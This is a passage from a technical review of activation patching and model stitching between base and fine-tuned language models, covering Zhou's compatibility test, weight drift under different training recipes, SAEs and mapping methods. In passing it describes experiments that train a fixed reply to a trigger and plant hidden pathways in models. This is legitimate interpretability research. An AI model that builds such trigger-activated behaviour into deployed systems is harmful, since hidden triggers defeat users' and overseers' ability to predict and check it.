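1. Both models continue the same prompt, always choosing the most likely token, until they disagree. Call the fine-tuned model's choice $t^+$ and the base model's choice $t^-$.
2. The experimenter cuts both models at the same depth, usually about 60% of the way up. The layers below the cut produce a state, $U_B$ or $U_F$. The layers above it are $L_B$ or $L_F$.
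3. Each state goes through each set of late layers, which gives four runs. In each run, the experimenter records the gap between the two tokens' scores, $Y(U,L) = \mathrm{logit}(t^+) - \mathrm{logit}(t^-)$.
4. The effect of replacing the base model's late layers with the fine-tuned ones is then computed once for each state:

$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_F) - Y(U_B, L_B) \qquad\qquad \Delta_F = Y(U_F, L_F) - Y(U_F, L_B)$$

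5. The result of the test is the difference, $C = \Delta_F - \Delta_B$.

If $C$ is near zero, the new late layers work equally well on either model's state. If $C$ is positive, they work better on the state from their own early layers. All four runs use the fine-tuned model's final normalization and output matrix, so they can't cause the difference.

Zhou ran the test on five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with 600 prompts for each pair. On average, the fine-tuned late layers moved the gap toward $t^+$ by 0.759 logits on the base model's state and by 2.439 logits on their own, so

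$$C = 2.439 - 0.759 = 1.680$$

The late layers therefore kept about 31% of their usual effect when they ran on the base model's state. $C$ was positive in all five pairs, from 1.253 for Llama-3.1-8B to 2.534 for Mistral-7B.

Scrambled output could produce a number similar to the 0.759 logits, so that figure doesn't by itself show that the late layers could read the base model's state. At these positions, the base model gives $t^-$ a higher logit than $t^+$ by construction, so a hybrid that gave both tokens equal logits would also count as a move toward $t^+$.

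Zhou's counts of top-scoring tokens make scrambling an unlikely explanation. On the base model's state, the switch to fine-tuned late layers left the top token unchanged in 51.4% of cases and made $t^+$ the new top token in 22.3%. A scrambled hybrid would rarely pick $t^+$ from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. On the fine-tuned model's state, the same switch made $t^+$ the new top token in 51.3% of cases. Since the full fine-tuned model always ranks $t^+$ first, the base model's late layers must already have ranked it first in nearly all the other cases. Some of these tokens were probably close runners-up in the base model, but its late layers evidently got a lot of usable information from the fine-tuned state.

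### Descendants of one base model

Zhou also applied the test to seven released models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 1,400 prompts and the same cut at layer 19 of 32.

| Fine-tuned model | $C$ in logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.535 |
| Tülu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.458 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.391 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | +1.570 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.646 |
| Tülu, after preference training | +1.732 |
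| Tülu, final | +2.202 |

A larger change in the late layers does not always depend more on the early layers that came with it. The late layers of OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, learned a lot, but they worked just as well on the state of the base model, which never had the mathematical training. On mathematical prompts, they moved the gap by 3.430 logits on the base model's state and by 3.275 on OpenMath2's own state.

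More training doesn't always raise $C$ either. Zhou continued pretraining the base model on code until its loss on unseen code fell by 4.66%, and $C$ on the common prompts was −0.002. $C$ rose with each checkpoint in the Tülu series, but the stages differ in data as well as method, so the increases can't be attributed to a particular kind of training.

### The same answers, requested in two ways

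These released models differ in too many ways to show what makes $C$ high or low. Zhou therefore trained pairs of models that gave identical responses and differed only in how the prompt asked for them. Each prompt contained a short problem, and the model had to give the answer as plain text, JSON, XML or a reversed string. One version of the prompt named the format in an ordinary instruction, while the other used an invented code such as "::DAX::".

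Both versions used LoRA with the same problems, responses and number of training steps, and the weight updates were almost the same size. Both learned the task, choosing the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. The table gives $C$ at the first response token for each of three training seeds.

| Base model | Ordinary instruction | Invented code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.83 | 3.88 | +3.05 |
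| | 0.37 | 9.87 | +9.50 |
| | 1.58 | 5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| | −3.82 | 2.91 | +6.73 |

The average differences were +5.56 logits for Qwen and +4.18 for Llama. The intervals are wide, roughly 3.1 to 9.5 and 2.1 to 6.7, but the difference was positive in all six runs. Partway through the analysis, Zhou changed the comparison token. The original depended on the prompt and so differed between the two versions in nearly every case, while the replacement was the same for both. The result also holds without any comparison token, but only barely for Qwen.

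Missing information explains this result well. The base model's early layers can represent a request for XML in ordinary words, but nothing in their training links "::DAX::" to XML. When the fine-tuned late layers run on the base model's state, they have to compute the code's meaning without help from the early layers. A change of basis explains the result less well, because the updates were about equally large and a general change of coordinates should affect both versions to a similar degree.

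All the Llama values for ordinary instructions are negative, so the fine-tuned late layers had a larger effect on the base model's state than on the fine-tuned model's state. This may be because either half of the fine-tuned model can supply much of the response alone, which leaves the late layers less to add when the early layers are also fine-tuned.

### Why a high C doesn't show a changed basis

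A simplified model shows how $C$ can be large when every direction keeps its meaning. Suppose the late layers only take a dot product with the state, so that $Y(U,L) = w_L \cdot h_U$. Then

$$C = (w_F - w_B)\cdot(h_F - h_B)$$

$C$ is positive whenever fine-tuning changes what the early layers write and what the late layers read along the same directions. This should happen often, because the two halves are trained together.

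The next table compares this with a real change of basis. In the first row, the early layers write a signal of strength 3 instead of 1, and the late layers multiply it by 2 instead of 1. In the second row, the fine-tuned model is just the base model with its stream rotated by 90 degrees.

| Change | Base state, base late layers | Base state, new late layers | New state, base late layers | New state, new late layers | $C$ |
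|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger signal, same direction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Same signal, rotated direction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

$C$ is 2 in both rows, so it can't distinguish them, but the hybrids' values can. After the rotation, both hybrids lose a signal that both complete models have. Papers that use the test should therefore report all four values, or at least $\Delta_B$ along with $C$, as Zhou recommends.

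Zhou also fitted a rotation between the checkpoints before patching, but the average $C$ barely changed. A single rotation of the whole stream is therefore an unlikely cause, though a few directions may still have changed.

### Which token positions carry the change

Patching selected positions gives more detail about what a state contains. Laubrock compared the base models of Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 2 7B with their checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning. The models read German texts and judged whether a human or an AI had written them. Laubrock scored these judgments with $d'$, which is 0 when a model can't tell the two kinds of text apart and negative when it tends to rank them the wrong way round.

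On textbook summaries, fine-tuning lowered $d'$ from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus and from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2. Laubrock then exchanged states between the base and fine-tuned models at layer 16 of 32. Giving the fine-tuned Apertus model the base model's states for the summary left $d'$ near zero, at −0.11. Giving it the base model's states for the question and answer cue after the summary raised $d'$ to 0.41. The pattern was the same in OLMo 2, where using the base model's states after the summary raised $d'$ from −0.50 to 0.04.

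From layer 14 onward, the states after the text carried the difference in both models, and the states of the text itself had no effect. In lower layers, the text states transferred between about a fifth and two thirds of the difference in Apertus but did not matter in OLMo 2. *KV-Cache Patching* describes a similar concentration in cached states, where a few pivotal positions accounted for most of the shift in the output.

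A failed patch at the text positions could have come too late. By layer 16, the positions after the text have already gathered information from the receiver's own version of the text, and replacing the text states doesn't undo that. The patch could therefore have no effect even if the receiver can read the donor's states.

A second task gives clearer evidence that the receiver can use the donor's states. Both base models were bad at judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and fine-tuning corrected this. In OLMo 2, Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's states, only for the statement, into the base model at layer 12. The base model's own weights did all the later processing, yet the patch transferred 82% of the improvement, raising $d'$ from 0.34 to 2.59.

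In Apertus, the fine-tuned states for the statement never transferred more than 23%, but the states after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. The base model's upper layers could therefore use the fine-tuned model's states at that depth. The statement patch probably failed because the statement positions didn't yet contain most of what fine-tuning had added.

Laubrock also found signs that some directions had changed. When classifiers trained to detect AI-written text from one checkpoint's activations were tested on the other's, they lost at most 0.15 in $d'$ on average at the text positions. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Classifiers trained on each checkpoint separately still worked there, so the information was still available, but partly along different directions. This is a reason to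 be more careful with patches at the answer position than elsewhere, although it doesn't show that the later layers use those directions.

### Hybrids that fall outside the range of both models

In Laubrock's stitching experiments, a hybrid often performed better or worse than both of the checkpoints it came from. The table shows results on the textbook summaries for Apertus hybrids cut after layer 8.

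| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |

One hybrid did better than both models and the other did worse than both. Researchers often express a patch as a share of the total effect:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{receiver}}{\text{donor} - \text{receiver}}$$

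Putting the fine-tuned model's first eight layers under the base model's upper layers gives a share of $(-0.50 - 0.43)/(-0.04 - 0.43)$, or 198%. Putting the base model's first eight layers under the fine-tuned upper layers gives 134%. Both shares exceed 100%, so neither is a fraction of a whole. Taken at face value, they mean that the change in the lower layers causes more than the total damage and the change in the upper layers partly reverses it.

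The two shares differ because the effect of changing the lower layers depends on which upper layers follow. With the notation of the four-cell test, the total effect of fine-tuning is

$$Y(U_F,L_F) - Y(U_B,L_B) = \Delta_B + E_B + C, \qquad E_B = Y(U_F,L_B) - Y(U_B,L_B)$$

where $E_B$ is the effect of putting the fine-tuned state into the base model. The reverse patch, which puts the base model's state into the fine-tuned model, removes $E_B + C$. If $C$ isn't zero, the two directions measure different things, and there is no single correct way to divide the total between early and late layers.

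Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derive the same decomposition for ordinary patching, with one model and two prompts, in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They ranked attention heads by importance using each patching direction, and in GPT-2 medium the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15 on one task. In their setting, the interaction disappears if everything after the patch is linear. When patching between checkpoints, the interaction can remain even then, because the later weights change too, as in the dot-product example.

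Interactions can be small. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) directly measured the interaction between two connected attention heads in GPT-2 small. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. They also show that patching one component at a time generally can't reveal whether such an interaction exists, so an experimenter has to test combinations of patches.

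Joining two networks could also push hybrids outside the original models' range. Laubrock tested this with statements about diverse facts, which both checkpoints judged about equally well. None of 14 Apertus hybrids and one of 14 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside the range, compared with 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids on the textbook summaries. So stitching doesn't generally disturb these models. But it may still have affected the textbook judgments, which were close to chance, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. The worst Apertus hybrid also gave less probability to the two permitted answers (0.39, compared with 0.68 and 0.83 for the original models). Laubrock notes that the right control, which the study didn't include, would be a near-chance judgment that fine-tuning hadn't changed.

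### States that no model produces on its own

Some researchers object that a hybrid's states never occur when either model runs normally, so its behavior may reveal little about either one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about patching in general and shows that common methods often push activations outside the range a model produces naturally. For example, if a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of one natural state, (1, 0), with the second coordinate of another, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

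Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a computation that natural inputs never trigger. A patch could then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Stitching takes the whole state from another model instead of mixing coordinates from different vectors, but the upper layers may still receive a state unlike any that occurred in their training.

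Zhou patched each model's own states back into it, and Laubrock confirmed that stitches at the very bottom and top of the network nearly reproduced the original models. These tests catch programming errors, but they don't involve unnatural states in the middle of the network. Laubrock also found that every stitched model still predicted ordinary text well, but Sharma and Trivedi's noise controls showed that fluent output is weak evidence that a model is using a foreign state properly.

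Moving the cut tests whether the result depends on where the models are joined. Zhou's $C$ was positive in all five model pairs at every depth tested. It averaged 1.667 with the cut at 40% of the depth, 1.795 at half depth, and 0.340 when only the last layer was exchanged. Some decline is inevitable because later cuts leave fewer layers to exchange.

Patching in both directions also helps distinguish a wrong basis from missing information. Disruption alone would usually make performance worse in both directions. It is therefore unlikely to explain the results of Laubrock's authorship task, where the base model's states after the text improved the fine-tuned model's judgments, but the fine-tuned model's states made the base model's judgments worse.

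Zhou's main test is also artificial because both models continue the same raw prompt, which isn't how people normally use a chat model. Zhou therefore repeated the test on text that each model had generated separately. The average $C$ was 1.51 on the instruction-tuned models' text and 1.49 on the base models' text, so the shared prompt didn't create the result. Zhou acknowledges that the hybrids are still unnatural in this second test.

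Measuring how far a patched state lies from natural ones isn't a reliable check. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they knew which successful patches relied on those pathways. On a task about gendered pronouns, distance to the nearest natural state was worse than chance at identifying these patches in every model.

A test of the later layers was more successful. It repeats the patched run while keeping each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer. If the answer depends on a hidden pathway, much of the model's preference for that answer should disappear. The test worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, but often failed when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

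In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons operating outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task for one method that excludes the directions known to carry the answer, then searches for others that work. That method is much more likely to find hidden pathways than copying a whole state. Liu and Chen patched only within single models, so their figures don't show how often hybrids of two checkpoints have the same problem. Researchers could apply the neuron test to those hybrids too.

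## How does compatibility change with longer training, higher learning rates and different methods?

Released pairs of checkpoints usually differ in data, method, learning rate and number of steps at once, so comparing them can't show which of these makes activations harder to exchange. A rough calculation of how far training can move the weights gives some idea of what to expect.

### An estimate of how far the weights move

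At each step, Adam changes a weight by about

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and $v$ is a running average of their squares. If the gradient is the same at every step, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is 1 or −1, so the weight moves by $\eta$ each time and by $\eta T$ over $T$ steps. If the gradient's sign is random, most of the movement cancels out, as in a random walk, and the weight typically ends up about $\eta\sqrt{T}$ from where it started.

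Over 500 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a weight moves by 0.01 if all the steps go in the same direction and by about 0.00045 if they behave like a random walk. In a matrix that takes a 4,096-dimensional stream as input, a typical weight is around $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, because weights of that size keep the output about as large as the input. The table gives each movement as a share of this typical weight. The last column uses the random-walk figure to calculate the largest rotation of the whole stream that such a matrix could have compensated for.

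| Training | Change if all steps agree | Change in a random walk | Most the whole stream can have turned (random walk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 (64%) | 0.00045 (2.9%) | 1.6° |
| 5,000 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 (640%) | 0.0014 (9%) | 5° |
| 500 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 (640%) | 0.0045 (29%) | 16° |

A tenfold higher learning rate moves the weights ten times as far, whether the steps all point in the same direction or in random ones. Ten times as many steps also moves them ten times as far if the steps point in the same direction, but only about three times as far if the directions are random. We should therefore expect the learning rate to matter more than the number of steps. Many runs also lower the learning rate during training. Lowering it linearly to zero halves the largest possible movement and reduces the random-walk movement by about 42%.

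Real training seems to be closer to the random walk. The weights of the instruction-tuned models discussed earlier differed from their base models' by 0.6 to 15.6% on average, although the models had probably trained for more than 500 steps. The angles are also upper limits, because a rotation needs matching changes that random movement wouldn't produce. Base-model SAEs failed on a chat version of Gemma v1 2B whose weights were unusually different from the base model's. This fits the expectation that large changes are riskier, but nobody has shown that the model's directions rotated.

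LoRA also limits rotation, because a rank-8 adapter can change a matrix only by adding a matrix of rank at most 8. If the original matrix reads every direction in the residual stream, the adapted matrix can compensate for a rotation only within a subspace of at most eight dimensions, so at least 4,088 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions must stay fixed. LoRA can still move activations a long way within a few dimensions, as in Wu's continual-learning study, where a single adapter moved them by up to 97% of their length. Learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning aren't directly comparable, because with LoRA, Adam updates two small matrices whose product is the change in the weights.

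### Stitching after controlled fine-tuning

The most direct evidence about training recipes comes from Sharma and Trivedi, who trained the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to respond in a particular way to one type of prompt. They used full fine-tuning (training all the weights) and LoRA at ranks 8 and 64, and varied the random seed and the number of examples and epochs (passes through the data). Every fine-tuned model gave the trained response to at least 99% of test prompts, while the Llama base model gave it to 4% and the Qwen base model to 40%.

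They then fed the base model's activations into each fine-tuned model at different layers. The table shows the first layer at which this lowered the rate of the trained response at least halfway to the base model's rate. The Llama model has 32 layers and the Qwen model has 28.

| Training examples | Llama, full fine-tuning | Llama, rank-8 LoRA | Llama, rank-64 LoRA | Qwen, full fine-tuning | Qwen, rank-8 LoRA | Qwen, rank-64 LoRA |
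|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 12 | 16 | never | 26 | never |
| 5,000 | 31 | 18 | 20 | never | never | never |
| 5,000 (second seed) | never | 16 | 20 | never | never | never |
| 5,000 (three epochs) | never | 20 | 18 | never | 26 | 26 |
| 20,000 | 31 | 14 | 16 | never | 26 | 26 |

In Llama, the switch happened 10 to 19 layers later after full fine-tuning than after LoRA, when it happened at all. More data and more epochs had no consistent effect. With rank-8 LoRA, for example, training on 20 times as many examples only moved the switch from layer 12 to layer 14. Changing the seed moved it by at most two layers in the Llama LoRA runs, but with full fine-tuning, the switch happened at layer 31 with one seed and never happened with the other.

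The checkpoints may still be compatible even if the switch happens late. If fine-tuned late layers still give the trained response when they run on base activations, they may well be reading those activations correctly and detecting the type of prompt. They might instead give that response to any unfamiliar activations, which stitching on other prompts could test.

The text generated at the deepest stitches is better evidence of incompatibility. At layers 30 and 31, the fully fine-tuned Llama models stopped giving the trained response and mostly produced degenerate text. But only one or two fine-tuned layers were in use at that depth, so some of this text may be what the base model writes for such prompts anyway.

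Sharma and Trivedi don't give the learning rates for these runs, so part of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning could come from the size of the updates. But when they used the same recipes to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B a fixed reply to a trigger, the methods differed no more than repeated runs did. The switch came at layers 3 to 8 with 1,000 examples and at layers 8 to 11 with 5,000, and extra epochs didn't move it deeper.

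Early in one LoRA run, the two checkpoints were so similar that stitching never caused a switch. The switch then appeared at layer 27 after 187 steps, at layer 24 after 374 and 655 steps, and at layer 23 at the end. Longer training apparently made the trained response depend more on what the earlier layers had learned, which could happen without any change in the coordinates.

### What nobody seems to have measured

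A search found no study that varies both the learning rate and the number of training steps in a text model and then tests patching or stitching directly, for either fine-tuning or continued pretraining. Zhou's experiment with continued pretraining on code comes close for one setting. The new model's late layers worked as well on the base model's state as on the new model's own state. But the experiment didn't compare learning rates or follow the effect over time.

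*Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) has the right design for this question, but it studies three language models that transcribe audio. The researchers fine-tuned each model at learning rates of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. They then patched the checkpoints from the first ten training steps in both directions at several depths and measured transcription errors on dialect recordings.

In their unpatched models, errors between steps 2 and 9 peaked at steps 6 to 8 with the highest learning rate and at steps 3 to 6 with the lower two. A patch from a checkpoint near its error peak could fail because the checkpoint itself works badly, so each hybrid needs to be compared with the unpatched model from the same step.

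Evidence about learning rate and duration in text models therefore has to come mostly from similarity scores, or by analogy from image models.

### Learning rate in an image-text model

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in a shared space. In zero-shot classification, CLIP labels a picture without further training by checking whether the picture's vector is closer to the vector for "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat". In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder 80 times, covering every combination of two methods (full fine-tuning and rank-8 LoRA), two datasets, four learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and five seeds.

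Xia then tested zero-shot classification on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 everyday categories. This closely resembles a stitching test with the identity map, because the fine-tuned image encoder must produce vectors that match those of the original text encoder. The original CLIP scored 60.2%. The table averages over learning rates and seeds.

| Training data | Method | Accuracy on the new task | Zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
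|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | Full fine-tuning | 99.0% | 11.3% |
| | LoRA | 96.6% | 45.1% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (pet breeds) | Full fine-tuning | 88.9% | 8.5% |
| | LoRA | 70.8% | 58.0% |

The averages make LoRA look better on Pets than it was, because they include the lowest learning rate, where it hardly learned the task and scored only 19%. It is fairer to compare the methods at their best learning rates. LoRA then reached 91.9% on the pet task and kept 51.9% on CIFAR-100, while full fine-tuning reached 91.2% and kept only 5.0%. LoRA therefore preserved much more of the match with the text encoder, with a similar score on the new task.

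The effect of the learning rate is clearest in the attention patterns. On EuroSAT, full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ spread attention slightly more evenly over the image, raising its entropy by 1.8%, but at 5 × 10⁻⁵ it concentrated attention, lowering entropy by 4.0%. With LoRA, entropy rose by 0.7 to 1.5% at every rate. In a supplementary analysis of activations on EuroSAT, Xia found an average CKA with the original model of 0.69 for full fine-tuning and 0.82 for LoRA.

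None of these measures isolates a change of basis. Attention can spread differently while every direction keeps its meaning. Zero-shot accuracy could fall because the image vectors have rotated away from the text vectors or because the encoder no longer distinguishes the CIFAR-100 categories. Testing whether a fitted rotation restores the accuracy would help separate these two explanations.

### Longer training

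The largest change came from a long fine-tuning run on CLIP. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the original image encoder's final vectors, then fine-tuned the encoder for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The SAE left 22% of the variance unexplained before fine-tuning and 128% afterwards, which means its errors became larger than the total variance in the data. Only 19% of the original features were still active, and CKA with the original model fell to 0.40.

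CKA fell in small language models too. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) pretrained four models with 0.4 to 57 million non-embedding parameters. They then fine-tuned all of each model's weights to pick out the answers to questions about who did what in a sentence, and compared the model after each epoch with its pretrained version. Early layers stayed stable, but CKA in the deeper layers dropped to between 0.25 and 0.49.

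These results probably overstate how much the activation space changes in ordinary language-model fine-tuning. Xia, Morelli and Griffiths all trained a task-specific classifier together with the model. If the final activations rotate, such a classifier can rotate with them with little effect on performance. A language model normally keeps the output matrix it learned in pretraining, so its last layers must keep producing activations in nearly the same coordinates.

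Most of the movement in language models may also happen early. Chopra found that activations had covered most of their eventual distance after the first 400 of 2,000 examples. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 86% of the increase in feature activity during reinforcement learning came in the first 50 steps. If most of the change comes this early, doubling the length of a run may add much less movement than the random-walk estimate suggests.

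### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and learns to make the rewarded ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues used both methods to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then compared models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task. On unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs, the reinforcement-learning model had a CKNNA of 0.94 with the original model, compared with 0.56 for the supervised model.

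CKNNA scores of 0.94 and 0.56 are far apart for models that are equally good at the task. But CKNNA ignores rotation, so neither score can establish whether the basis changed. Shenfeld and colleagues matched the models on accuracy rather than on learning rate or number of steps, so the supervised model may also have had larger updates.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer half the time, a correct answer with worked steps 40% of the time, and a correct one-line answer 10% of the time. If only correctness earns a reward, reinforcement learning can remove the wrong answers and keep the other two in proportion, at 80% and 20%. The new distribution has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the old one, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. Supervised training on the correct one-line answers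 would train the model to give them every time, which would raise the divergence to 2.30.

Experiments support the idea that the source of the training answers matters more than the algorithm. On the science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared two methods that train on the model's own answers with two that train on answers from other sources. The first two changed the output probabilities less for the same accuracy, whether or not they also learned from mistakes. In a small image-classification task, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the labels were chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model. These experiments measured outputs and forgetting, not activations, so it's only an inference that supervised training on a model's own answers would also keep its activations close to the original.

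Rounding may explain why reinforcement learning can also seem to leave most weights unchanged. Many runs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Near 0.016, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are at least 0.00006 apart, so a change of 0.00002 is lost unless the software keeps a more precise copy of the weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with 32-bit numbers, performance was identical but the updates were no longer sparse. Unchanged weights are therefore a poor reason to assume that a method preserves the basis.

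Du and colleagues followed individual features through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained one SAE on activations from the original model and all later checkpoints, then kept it fixed. At layer 27 of 28, the unexplained variance rose only from 52.1% to 53.9%. The Jaccard similarity between the features active in the original model and those active at the current checkpoint fell gradually from 1 to 0.716. Changes in average feature activity were several times larger at layer 27 than at layers 6 and 13.

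The features seem to have changed mainly in how active they were, not in what they meant. But the SAE was trained on activations from every checkpoint, so it could have learned any new directions as well as the old ones. The small rise in error is therefore much weaker evidence of compatibility than it would be if the SAE had been trained only on the original model. An SAE that misses half of the variance could also miss changes in that half.

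A steering experiment by Du and colleagues gives better evidence for a few directions. They took the features that reinforcement learning had strengthened and added their directions to the original model's activations at layer 27. The share of answers in the required format rose from 9% to 60%, compared with 53% for the trained model. Random directions had no similar effect. The original model could therefore use these directions in much the same way as the trained model, although only one layer and the output matrix came after the intervention.

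### Has the basis changed, or what the model represents?

A falling similarity score or a failing SAE can mean that old features have moved to new directions, or that the model now represents different things. Morelli and colleagues interpret their SAE's failure as a fundamental change of basis. But a rotation alone would have left CKA at 1, and they measured 0.40, so rotation can't be the whole explanation. Training a classifier tends to pull pictures of the same class together and push classes apart, which changes CKA even in a fixed basis. The encoder might also have started using directions that the SAE hadn't learned.

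McCann's test with separately trained Pythia models could help identify why the original SAE fails. If the SAE works again after a fitted rotation, most of the failure came from changed coordinates. If it still fails, the new activations contain something the old dictionary can't represent.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained with reinforcement learning, using 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions. In each model, Nabi computed the direction between the average activations for the two groups. The two models' directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.45, averaged over layers, but classifiers trained separately for each model could still tell the groups apart almost perfectly. Nabi concludes that the information survived while its direction changed.

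The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain. In 1,024 dimensions, most unrelated directions have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so 0.45 is far higher than they would give. As with Ward and colleagues' steering vectors, the angle could also come from the same features in different proportions. A classifier given only the words of the questions scored 0.99 at telling the two groups apart, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so many different directions could separate them.

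A split-half baseline within one model and a test of whether the original model's direction can classify the trained model's activations would help here too. Nabi didn't train the second checkpoint, so even with these checks, other differences in how its developers made it could explain part of the change.

### Methods that limit drift

Morelli and colleagues tested two simple methods on CLIP for keeping a fine-tuned model close to its starting point. WiSE-FT averages the original and fine-tuned weights after training. The other method penalizes the squared distance between each image's new and original vectors during training.

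| Training | CKA with the original | Variance the original SAE misses | Original features still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 22% | 100% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 128% | 19% |
| Averaging the weights | 0.83 | 65% | 43% |
| Penalizing distance | 1.00 | 23% | 67% |

With the distance penalty, the original SAE worked almost as well as before, even though a third of the original features were no longer active. This is what we'd expect if the basis stays the same while the model changes which features it uses. The penalty also makes copying activations between the models safer, since it keeps their vectors close together. But Morelli and colleagues applied it only to the encoder's final vectors, so it doesn't guarantee that vectors in the layers below stay close too.

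Their own method, SAE-FT, allows vectors to move as long as the original SAE can describe the movement. If $\Delta r$ is the change in an image's vector, $\Delta s$ the change in its SAE features and $W_d$ the matrix of feature directions, one part of the penalty is

$$\lVert \Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\rVert^2$$

SAE-FT also discourages features from activating on an image if they were inactive for that image in the original model, so the encoder has to learn the task mostly by strengthening or weakening existing features. On ImageNet and altered versions of it, SAE-FT matched or exceeded the best existing methods.

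For language models, *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* puts the penalty on the weights instead. Before training, it finds the $k$ strongest input and output directions of each matrix, $V_k$ and $U_k$, using the singular value decomposition. It then adds to the loss

$$\lambda\,\lVert U_k^\top (W - W_0)V_k\rVert_F^2$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages changes in how the matrix turns its strongest inputs into its strongest outputs, and leaves the rest of the matrix free to learn. The experiments protected 768 directions and needed 6% more computing time than ordinary fine-tuning.

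The paper reports that activations stayed closer to the base model's. Benchmark gains over ordinary supervised fine-tuning on mathematics were modest. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average mathematics score rose from 37.8 to 39.2 and the average on other subjects from 52.7 to 53.4. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both averages improved by 0.3 points or less.

Despite its name, the penalty doesn't prevent every rotation that matters for patching. It strongly discourages mixing among the main input directions, which it protects, but does little to stop one of them from tilting slightly toward a minor, unprotected direction. Suppose two protected directions have equal strength $\sigma$, and fine-tuning rotates them into each other by 10 degrees. The penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is $4\sigma^2(1-\cos 10°)$, or about $0.06\sigma^2$. If one of them instead tilts by 10 degrees toward an unprotected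 direction, the penalty is only $\sigma^2(1-\cos 10°)^2$, or about $0.0002\sigma^2$.

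## When is a learned map between the two models needed?

Nearly all the hybrids of base and fine-tuned models described so far passed activations across unchanged, and most stayed fluent. If a pair used different coordinates, an experimenter could fit a map from one residual stream to the other and patch through it. But a map with millions of parameters can also supply information that the donor's state lacks, in which case a successful patch would be weak evidence that the checkpoints were compatible.

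### Five kinds of map

Let $\mu_B$ and $\mu_F$ be the mean activations of the base and fine-tuned models on the same tokens. The table lists the usual ways to turn a base activation $h$ into one for the fine-tuned model, with the number of learned values each map needs in a 4,096-dimensional stream.

| Map | Result | Values to learn | Differences it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | $h$ | 0 | None |
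| Mean shift | $h + \mu_F - \mu_B$ | 4,096 | A constant shift |
| Procrustes | $\mu_F + Q(h - \mu_B)$ | 8.4 million | Also a rotation or reflection |
| Affine | $Wh + b$ | 16.8 million | Also stretching and mixing of directions |
| Small neural network | $W_2\,g(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$ | 33.6 million with 4,096 hidden units | Also changes that depend on the input |

The Procrustes map has an exact solution, which Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2026), in *Rotate2Think*, give in this centered form. First compute the cross-covariance of the two models' activations over all tokens $i$, then take its singular value decomposition and drop the singular values:

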